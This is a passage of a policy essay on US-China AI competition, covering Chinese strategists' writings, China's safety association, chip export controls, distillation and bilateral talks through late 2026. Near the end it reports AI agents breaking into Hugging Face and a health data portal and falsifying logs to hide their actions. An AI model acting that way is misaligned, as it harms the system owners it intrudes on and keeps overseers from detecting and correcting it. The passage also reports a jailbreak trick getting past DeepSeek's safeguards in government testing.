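- Later that year the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that AI had become a national strategy.

China followed with its own plan in July 2017, which some Western analysts found very similar to the American reports. The study concludes that American success became a main source of anxiety for Chinese strategists and sped up China's plans.

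Some of the articles closely follow the logic of the security dilemma. Americans could describe the Third Offset as a way to deter war, but Wang Li, of a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote that it was meant to "widen the gap with potential opponents" and that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University went further, warning that "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Aschenbrenner's fear of a rival's lead is much the same, though Hu wrote eight years earlier and was worried only about AlphaGo and an American command system.

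In a few articles, fear of falling behind also competes with caution. One pair of writers acknowledged that military AI had safety and reliability problems but argued that armies everywhere would find it "necessary". Li Hao and Du Yanbo disagreed, warning that AI could bring the armed forces "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The study found few others who shared their caution.

These writers described their own military's progress as slow, while American news outlets ran headlines saying that China was winning. Some thought China trailed the United States, Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use. People in each country were urging their government to catch up with the other.

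They may have exaggerated. Wang's employer stood to gain if the government believed it was behind, as American contractors do. The choice of articles also favours enthusiasts, because officers who think AI is overrated are less likely to write about it. According to the study, the articles do not give the Chinese military's official position, so they show what military experts argued, not what the armed forces then built or failed to test.

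Fear is also hard to separate from admiration. If China copied the American reports because they looked like good policy, it might have done so without any rivalry. The number of mentions doesn't show which motive was at work, because the United States was both the main rival and the leader in AI. The quotations are better evidence of fear, but they come from a handful of articles.

The mood may have changed since 2022. One researcher told MIT FutureTech that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had mainly wanted not to fall too far behind the United States, but that many people now noticed confidence in the new plan. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare. Greater confidence might not make the race calmer, because in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that discover they are level have more reason to cut corners on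 safety.

### How China got a safety institute

China's habit of watching America has also produced a safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

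A few Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In 2021 a committee under the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. The committee's chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, also advises the State Council. In 2023 prominent Chinese academics signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit. The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at the summit, and several of China's leading AI thinkers decided they wanted China to have one too.

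Chinese panellists at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea in June 2024. A month later the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it already. A network of existing universities and research centres eventually took on the role, so the government did not have to choose among the competing groups.

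CnAISDA's members include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented the association in Paris and seems closely connected to it. But in June 2025 it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. By contrast, the British institute started with more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA does not test models, and Singer and colleagues think its main job is to represent China abroad.

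CnAISDA is a useful counterexample to the claim that tension makes AI less safe. China set up this safety body partly because its rival, the United States, had one and China wanted a place in the same discussions. The Lancaster study expresses a similar hope about weapons. If Chinese strategists copy American ideas anyway, good American safety practices could spread too. But China could also copy a weaker American commitment to safety. A few months after CnAISDA's launch, Washington dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, though the institute kept many of its functions.

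### Tests and binding rules

China's binding rules are strictest about content. Rules issued in 2022 require companies to label deepfakes clearly, and the 2023 rules on generative AI introduced the tests for politically sensitive answers. The final 2023 rules were softer than the draft, which Singer and colleagues attribute to a domestic concern, Beijing's wish for economic growth after the COVID lockdowns.

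The five-year plan also recommends "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks emerge. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's early internet companies grew under a similar approach. This approach works reasonably well for scams and bad advice, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm might already have happened by the time officials stepped in.

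China has relied more on voluntary work for such risks. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments that an industry alliance drew up under the industry ministry's guidance. Three others signed the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Some members of CnAISDA test models for content that embarrasses China and for dangers such as advice on chemical weapons, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of those members, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that sets red lines for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

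Chinese laboratories have mostly done worse than American ones in safety comparisons. In September 2025, the renamed American institute reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. In July, the Future of Life Institute had given DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Zhipu, an F for safety. The highest grade for an American company was a C+.

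Neither comparison is entirely fair. The first came from the US government, which had an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but other testers can check the result because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. The second rewards companies for publishing policies and volunteering information, which is less common in China, where the state regulates AI more. Both also describe models and practices from 2025. Still, the gap in the first comparison, 94 percent against 8, is large, and it reflects what the models did rather than what the companies published.

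### Sincere concern or diplomacy

Western readers disagree about whether any of this reflects real concern. Some had taken a Chinese AI guideline as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty limiting AI. In the forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous writer in China, called the guideline a public relations statement that nobody in China was discussing, and added that Chinese scientists know which phrases please Western colleagues. Even strictly enforced rules would be weak evidence that Beijing wants a treaty, because a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting fewer nuclear weapons.

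Commenters objected that the post gave almost no evidence, and one who had lived in China reported that an interview on AI safety had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat. Lao Mein also predicted that if nothing changed, China would have no more of a safety field in five years than it had in 2023. Less than two years later China had CnAISDA, so the prediction seems too pessimistic, although the association would not have changed Lao Mein's mind because it has no staff.

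There is good evidence that some of the scientists are sincere. Yao told a large conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The event was meant to celebrate Chinese AI, and he had little to gain from alarming people there.

The leadership's views are harder to judge. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The five-year plan repeated the idea a year later. These documents are better evidence of concern than Xi's speeches abroad because they instruct Chinese officials. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's founders may have influenced the leaders' thinking, but that Beijing probably supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in global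 discussions.

Both readings are probably right about different people. Yao and Xue may be frightened of AI while the officials who support them mainly want China to have a say in international rules. Officials might also start out wanting influence and come to share the scientists' concern. A rule that made Chinese companies delay a model because it was too good at hacking or biology would be much stronger evidence that the leadership is worried, because China would have to give up some of the speed it wants.

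### The limits of public sources

Many Chinese texts about the race are written for foreigners. *Beyond the AI Race*, an English-language essay by Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, argues that talk of a race puts speed first and makes it harder to cooperate on risks. The essay may be sincere, but it also suits a government that wants Washington to stop treating AI as a contest. It gives no example of a Chinese laboratory that cut its testing because of American pressure.

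Some documents differ between their Chinese and English versions. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Its launch statement, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, also differs. The English version says that countries want to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", and the Chinese version adds development. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten humanity, while the Chinese version calls only for early warnings. Both versions mention catastrophic and existential risks, so the association was not hiding its main concern from Chinese readers.

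Even translations that aren't meant to persuade can mislead readers. CSET's translators render the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both, and tell readers that they chose case by case. A search of their English texts for "AI safety" will therefore miss some relevant passages and return others about censorship or spying.

Because of censorship, a Chinese scholar who thought the party's AI policy reckless would have trouble saying so in print. Agreement among published scholars is therefore weaker evidence of what scholars believe than it would be in a country where critics could publish freely. However, the dispute between enthusiasts and sceptics in the military journals suggests that some technical disagreement is safe.

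Omissions from official documents are the hardest evidence to interpret. Beijing uses five-year plans and cabinet opinions to direct thousands of officials, so if it wanted the whole country to race to superintelligence, it would probably say so there. But a small secret project would not appear in them. The Lancaster study used only open articles, and no outsider can say what the military's classified plans contain. A superintelligence project would still need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a plan.

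## The industrial record: chip controls, spending and the gap between models

The US government has acted on its worries about China most directly by limiting who can buy chips. If tension has changed the pace of AI, the effect should be visible in how much compute each country has, how much its companies spend and how far apart the two countries' models are.

The effect of US-China tension is fairly clear in China, where American export controls have made AI development harder and chipmaking more urgent. It is much harder to find in the United States, because companies had many other reasons to spend more in the same years.

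### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. Before shipping a chip, an exporter has to work out three things:

1. Whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The usual measure is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on.
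2. Where the chip is going and whom it is for. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever it operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).
3. How BIS will treat the application. Under a "presumption of denial" it nearly always refuses. Under "case-by-case review" it may agree, often with conditions.

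The rules also apply to chips made outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over many foreign products that depend on American technology.

A country that cannot buy chips can try to make them, so the controls also cover chipmaking machines. Washington needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that Chinese factories would otherwise buy. The most advanced machines, from the Dutch company ASML, print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. China has been unable to buy them since Trump's first term. Chan (2026) told Congress in April that Chinese factories have to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. The Cairo Review says that Washington dragged both allies into the dispute and that they still resist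 parts of the policy.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking machines. It also limited what Americans could do for Chinese chipmakers. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who had recently said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible".
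- October 2023: BIS stopped using the speed of a chip's connections as a test, which a designer could pass by slowing the connections and leaving the processor alone. It looked instead at performance density, or processing power for a given chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and tightened the limits on machines, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch ones.
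- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips.
- January 2025: Biden's officials published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, Trump's officials said they would not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports.
- April 2025: Washington banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.
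- September 2025: BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. This could affect tens of thousands of companies, according to Liu (2025), in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*. Ten days later China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments suspended these measures, the American one until 9 November 2026 (Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025)).
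- January 2026: BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The US government takes a 25 percent fee, according to Pillsbury (2026). Under conditions in the Federal Register, China may receive at most half as many of any such chip as American customers do.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in other countries.

The controls have loosened as well as tightened. Washington banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, but nine months later it was willing to consider allowing sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese companies cannot know which American chips they will be able to buy in two years, which gives them a reason to prefer Chinese chips even when American ones are legal.

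American accounts of the purpose of the chip controls have also changed. In 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, described a "clear focus on military applications", according to South China Morning Post's *New US curbs on chip exports to China set to escalate battle*. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) said the December 2024 rules were aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and weakening its chip industry. A Chinese official who read the first account and then the second could reasonably conclude that the target had grown from the military to the whole industry, and that kind of conclusion makes a security dilemma worse.

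### The rule before the Shenzhen summit

The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to its official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from China and other countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. Before then, many companies understood the law to allow a data centre in Malaysia to buy Nvidia chips without a licence and rent them to a Chinese laboratory. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had reached data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

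Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). That is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest American data centres use hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A Chinese laboratory can still rent enough chips for experiments, but far too few to match an American company's largest training runs.

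Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that splitting work between sites does not avoid the limit if the sites operate as one pool. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send any advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. BIS exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat.

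The Cairo Review objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that no company linked to the Chinese military would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. That is probably right, but the new rule is mainly about training. A civilian company can train a model in Malaysia without any military data and take the finished model home.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS issued, and the Commerce Department had resisted it for some time, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. Trump said that between his treasury and commerce secretaries, one wanted good relations with China and the other wanted a "blow-up". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the first good-faith effort in a year and a half to close loopholes. The rule will still depend on enforcement by the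 Commerce Department.

A scandal also seems to have influenced the timing. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before over revelations connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into the diversion of chips to China. The tightening may therefore reflect official embarrassment as much as new fear of China.

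### What the controls did to Chinese developers

The controls slow Chinese laboratories by limiting their compute, as Chan says, but they also have less money than American laboratories. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Chan puts Microsoft's AI investment at about $80 billion in 2025. When he testified, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

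Chinese companies could not match that spending even if the controls disappeared tomorrow. But DeepSeek's founder has said that his problem was chips, not money, and investors might offer other Chinese laboratories more money if the laboratories could buy more good chips with it. This makes it hard to say how much of the compute gap comes from the controls.

The shift to Chinese chips is easier to trace. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's. A share can mislead, because it rises when foreign sellers have to leave, even if local factories produce no more than before. The production plans are better evidence:

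- Huawei is expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026.
- Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000.
- Chinese chip factories want to increase their advanced output fivefold within one to two years.

Each of these chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

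China would have built a chip industry without the controls, though probably more slowly. It founded SMIC, its largest chip manufacturer, in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. The AI laboratories' behaviour supports Chan's view that the American controls sped this up. Most of them used Nvidia chips while they could, and they have since had to help Huawei and Cambricon make their chips work well with AI software. A private company has little reason to do that work if it can buy a better chip.

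Scarcity also pushed Chinese laboratories to get more out of each chip. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computing and memory needed to relate parts of a long text to each other. Moonshot AI built a model that stores its numbers in only four bits. This makes it cheaper to run, though research has found that very low precision can make models worse.

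American laboratories use some of the same methods, because efficiency saves money everywhere. Chan thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. Chinese laboratories publish many of their results, so American developers can apply the same methods to far more chips. To that extent, controls meant to slow China may have sped up AI in general.

A natural experiment could show more precisely what the controls do. It would use an event that affects some companies and not others, for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. The November rule comes fairly close, because it mainly affects Chinese laboratories that rent a lot of compute abroad, and its date seems to have depended partly on the scandal. Researchers could compare the size and timing of those laboratories' new models, before and after February 2027, with those of laboratories that train in China.

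The comparison would have flaws. Laboratories that rent abroad are probably more ambitious. Some may also have prepared for the rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls "long-awaited". Others might move their work back to China and compete for the same domestic chips, which would slow the comparison group too. But the two groups' records before the rule would at least show whether they had been progressing at similar speeds.

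### Open weights and distillation

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the best American ones are not. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and its chief executive described the model as fast, capable and inexpensive.

Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to release open-weight models. A company with too few chips to serve millions of users can publish its model and let them run it on their own hardware. But Meta was publishing open-weight models without that shortage, and latecomers often give models away to win users. Chan treats open release mainly as a way to get Chinese AI adopted around the world.

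If the shortage did contribute, the controls may have reduced safety without speeding up anyone's AI development. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can train away its safeguards. The Cairo Review notes that some Chinese companies released advanced models without the protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that Anthropic considers a priority.

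Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives Chinese companies another way to cope with the shortage of compute, because it takes less compute than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was asking the questions. All three companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, but they have reported the same pattern.

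Chan takes the campaigns seriously and wants to stop them. He also thinks they cannot fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and American researchers recognise the Chinese laboratories' published work as original. In 2022, as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese.

If Chinese laboratories learn from each new American model through distillation, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and the American lead grows by less than the Americans might expect. The dispute has also led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share information about distillation campaigns, which suggests that a common Chinese rival can get competing American companies to work together, at least on protecting their products.

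### How far behind China is

Chan told Congress that China's top models trailed American ones by "several months or more". Edelman also estimated the gap in months. Abiri's estimate is hard to compare with theirs because it measures the gap in scores, using percentages.

Suppose the best American model scores 60 on a test and gains two points a month, while the best Chinese model scores 52 and improves at the same rate. China is eight points, or four months, behind. If both countries' progress doubled to four points a month and China stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points. When a test becomes too easy, the gap in points can be small even if the rival is far behind. Once the leader scores 98 percent, a rival a year behind may already score 95.

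Both kinds of estimate usually cover only models that people outside the company can use. If American companies tested their models for longer before releasing them, China could therefore appear to be catching up even if its laboratories had made no extra progress. Opponents of testing could then use the smaller apparent gap as an argument against it.

Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips to run them on would be stronger. Safety tests measure something else, so the American government's test of DeepSeek's safeguards, for example, is weak evidence of how capable the model is.

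The gap of some months between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether four years of chip controls have worked, because that depends on how large the gap would have been without them. The Cairo Review treats the gap as a sign of failure, and claims that even Eric Schmidt, whose commission had recommended tighter controls, now basically admits that they have failed. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark drew the opposite lesson in 2025, saying that DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had unlimited compute.

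Chan gives several reasons why China has been able to keep up, including efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation. Stricter enforcement could reduce all of these except the efficient models. If the gap widens after the November rule, that would suggest loopholes had been keeping it small. If it stays the same, efficiency and Chinese chips probably matter more than supporters of the controls think.

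### What Americans would have spent anyway

American companies cite China when they ask for permits and electricity, but they had other reasons to spend $650 billion. Each feared losing to the others, computing was getting cheaper, and customers were buying more AI. These changes happened in the same years that tension with China grew, so the rise in spending alone cannot show how much any one cause contributed.

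Chan's figure for Microsoft links to a company post of 3 January 2025, so it includes planned as well as past spending. DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese model that shocked American investors and officials, on 20 January. Microsoft therefore did not choose that budget in response to R1, although it could already have been worried about China.

A better study would look at what companies changed after unexpected Chinese releases. If fear of China drives spending, budgets should rise more after these releases than after equally impressive ones by American competitors. The study would still miss slow effects, such as years of talk about China making politicians more supportive of data centres.

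If, for illustration, fear of China accounted for a tenth of the planned $650 billion, that would be $65 billion, more than Alibaba plans to spend in three years. The effect on pace could still be modest. Scott Alexander assumes that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. On that assumption, having 10 percent less compute would set American developers back by about 17 to 33 days.

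The controls both hurt and help American companies. Nvidia and the makers of chipmaking machines lose Chinese customers, which leaves them with less money for research. The Cairo Review estimates the cost to the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. But chips that China cannot buy may go to American laboratories, and the January 2026 conditions protect those buyers by requiring exporters to show that sales to China will not take factory capacity away from American orders. It is not clear whether the controls speed up or slow down American AI overall.

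### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

Many supporters of export controls, including Amodei, hope that American laboratories will use a longer lead to be more careful, as the leader does in Armstrong's model. For this to work, the controls have to widen the lead, and the laboratories have to slow down or test more instead of using the lead to get further ahead.

The second condition is more doubtful. A government that wants "as large of a lead as possible", as Sullivan put it, has no obvious point at which it would be willing to give some of it up, and Trump has treated the lead as a reason to test less. The November rule restricts what foreigners may do with American chips, but its summary lists no requirement for American laboratories to do anything with the time they might gain.

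Competition at home also limits how long a laboratory can pause. If an American laboratory is nine months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company, it cannot safely pause for more than a month. It can use its full lead over China to pause only if the American companies agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

Supporters can reply that the US lead at least makes it possible to slow down. If China were level, hardly anyone in Washington would consider a slowdown, and the best safety rules would have no political chance. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said late in 2026 that they had slowed internal development, so companies will sometimes give up speed. It is unclear whether they would have done so with a Chinese laboratory right behind them.

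Critics think the controls will eventually destroy the lead they are meant to protect by pushing China to make its own chips. Whether a delay now is worth that risk depends largely on when AI becomes dangerous. If superintelligence arrives within two or three years, a few months gained now could matter a great deal, and Chinese EUV machines will come too late. If it takes 15 years, the United States may have gained only a temporary delay while giving China a strong reason to build an independent chip industry. Someone who expects superintelligence soon therefore has more reason to support the controls than someone who shares their view of China but expects it later.

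The controls may also worsen the rivalry. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. It also cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

There is some evidence of escalation. China's commerce ministry called the September 2025 rule "extremely malicious", though governments often use such language with little consequence to themselves. The restrictions on rare earths were more serious, because they hurt foreign manufacturers and reduced Chinese exporters' sales. Yet both sides backed down within weeks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders publicly praised their relationship a year later, despite the new chip rule. So the controls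 can provoke retaliation, but they have not steadily worsened relations.

The Cairo Review goes too far when it says American policy has blocked progress on international AI safety. Earlier summits between the US and China in 2026 had already produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, while most of the chip controls were still in force. The Review has a better case that the controls make deeper cooperation harder, since Beijing has little reason to help Washington manage a technology that Washington is trying to keep from it.

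Self-reliance would also make a future agreement harder to enforce. As long as Chinese laboratories depend on American chips, Washington can track some of the supply and threaten to cut it off. It could not cut off chips that China makes with its own machines, and inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count them.

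## The record of talks between the two countries

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since 2023. So far they have produced a few shared principles and a plan to warn each other of accidents, but they are still far from letting inspectors count each other's chips. This modest record helps to show whether two rivals can limit a shared danger while competing.

### Bletchley Park, Geneva and Lima

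Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States refused to.

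The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi reached a more definite commitment in Lima that November. In separate accounts of their meeting, both governments affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been American policy since 2022, so the United States gave up nothing, and there is no public sign that China had planned to do otherwise. But the commitment's meaning is at least clear, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

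### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi's first summit of 2026, held in Beijing in May, led to a Board of Trade, according to Ng. Specific plans on AI came in September.

The current talks on AI began as part of trade talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss tariffs and other economic disputes. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions in its last line that they also discussed AI. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

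Four days later, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Within hours, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI must always stay under human control. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese account of their talks, in which Xi also suggested that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

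The leaders signed no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government published its own list of results, and the two lists, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese wrote "AI". The Americans also promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese promised it "in" November.

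Such similar wording suggests that officials negotiated it, so it is better evidence of an agreement than either leader's speeches. Either side could still easily drop the agreement, because neither signed anything.

China also wants to discuss AI outside its talks with the United States. When asked whether the new dialogue would be enough for global governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In July, China had launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

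### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct way to report serious incidents, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* in Mint. After the leaders met on 19 November, China published an account promising more cooperation on AI. A day later the United States had not published its own account, The Straits Times reported.

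The day after he rejected "globalist regulation" at the summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence might be "too super". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). Xi may not have been the main reason for his change of position, since Trump was under pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

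Also on 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would be much broader than the Lima commitment. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account has no specific limits on military systems either (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

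The two leaders may have agreed on this in conversation and left it out of the documents, or Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi as a military commitment. Readers could compare two official texts after Lima, but this time they have only a television interview with Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. It would be premature to count the understanding as a Chinese promise until Beijing confirms it.

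Even if Bessent is right, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. A commander might approve a whole operation in advance and let software pick the targets, or might have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. It would lose some of that speed if commanders had to confirm every strike, but hardly any if they approved the operation in advance.

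### The dialogue due by November

It is unclear whether the formal dialogue ever took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and both governments could count that as the promised exchange. But press reports up to early December do not mention a separate session, with named delegates, an agenda or a result.

The two militaries' talks that month are much better documented. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An AI session at the same level would probably have left a similar public record, although either government could have kept it secret.

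Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), Washington has cut back the G20's own agenda and treats the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders. That leaves little room for a wider agreement on AI, but the meeting gives both governments a deadline for working out the details of the incident channel. Trade is more urgent, though, because their truce runs out on 10 January and they still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. If the leaders published a definition of an "incident" and named an office at each end of the channel, they would make much more progress than with another statement in favour of human control.

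### How an incident channel could work

Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health data portal. If agents like these entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take it for an American attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not an attack.

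Paul Triolo and other specialists described to VOA what a channel would need. Put together, their suggestions would work roughly like this:

1. The company discovers that its system has done something dangerous and tells its own government.
2. Officials check whether the incident is serious enough to notify the other country.
3. Technical staff contact their counterparts and explain what has happened and whether it is over.
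4. If the incident affects nuclear command or something similarly critical, the message goes quickly to both leaders.

Triolo says the first step would require both countries to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. All three of the AI regulations China had by early 2025 already included some form of incident reporting, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). In the United States, California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is much too long when another country thinks it is under attack. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and agents that falsify logs make incidents harder to notice.

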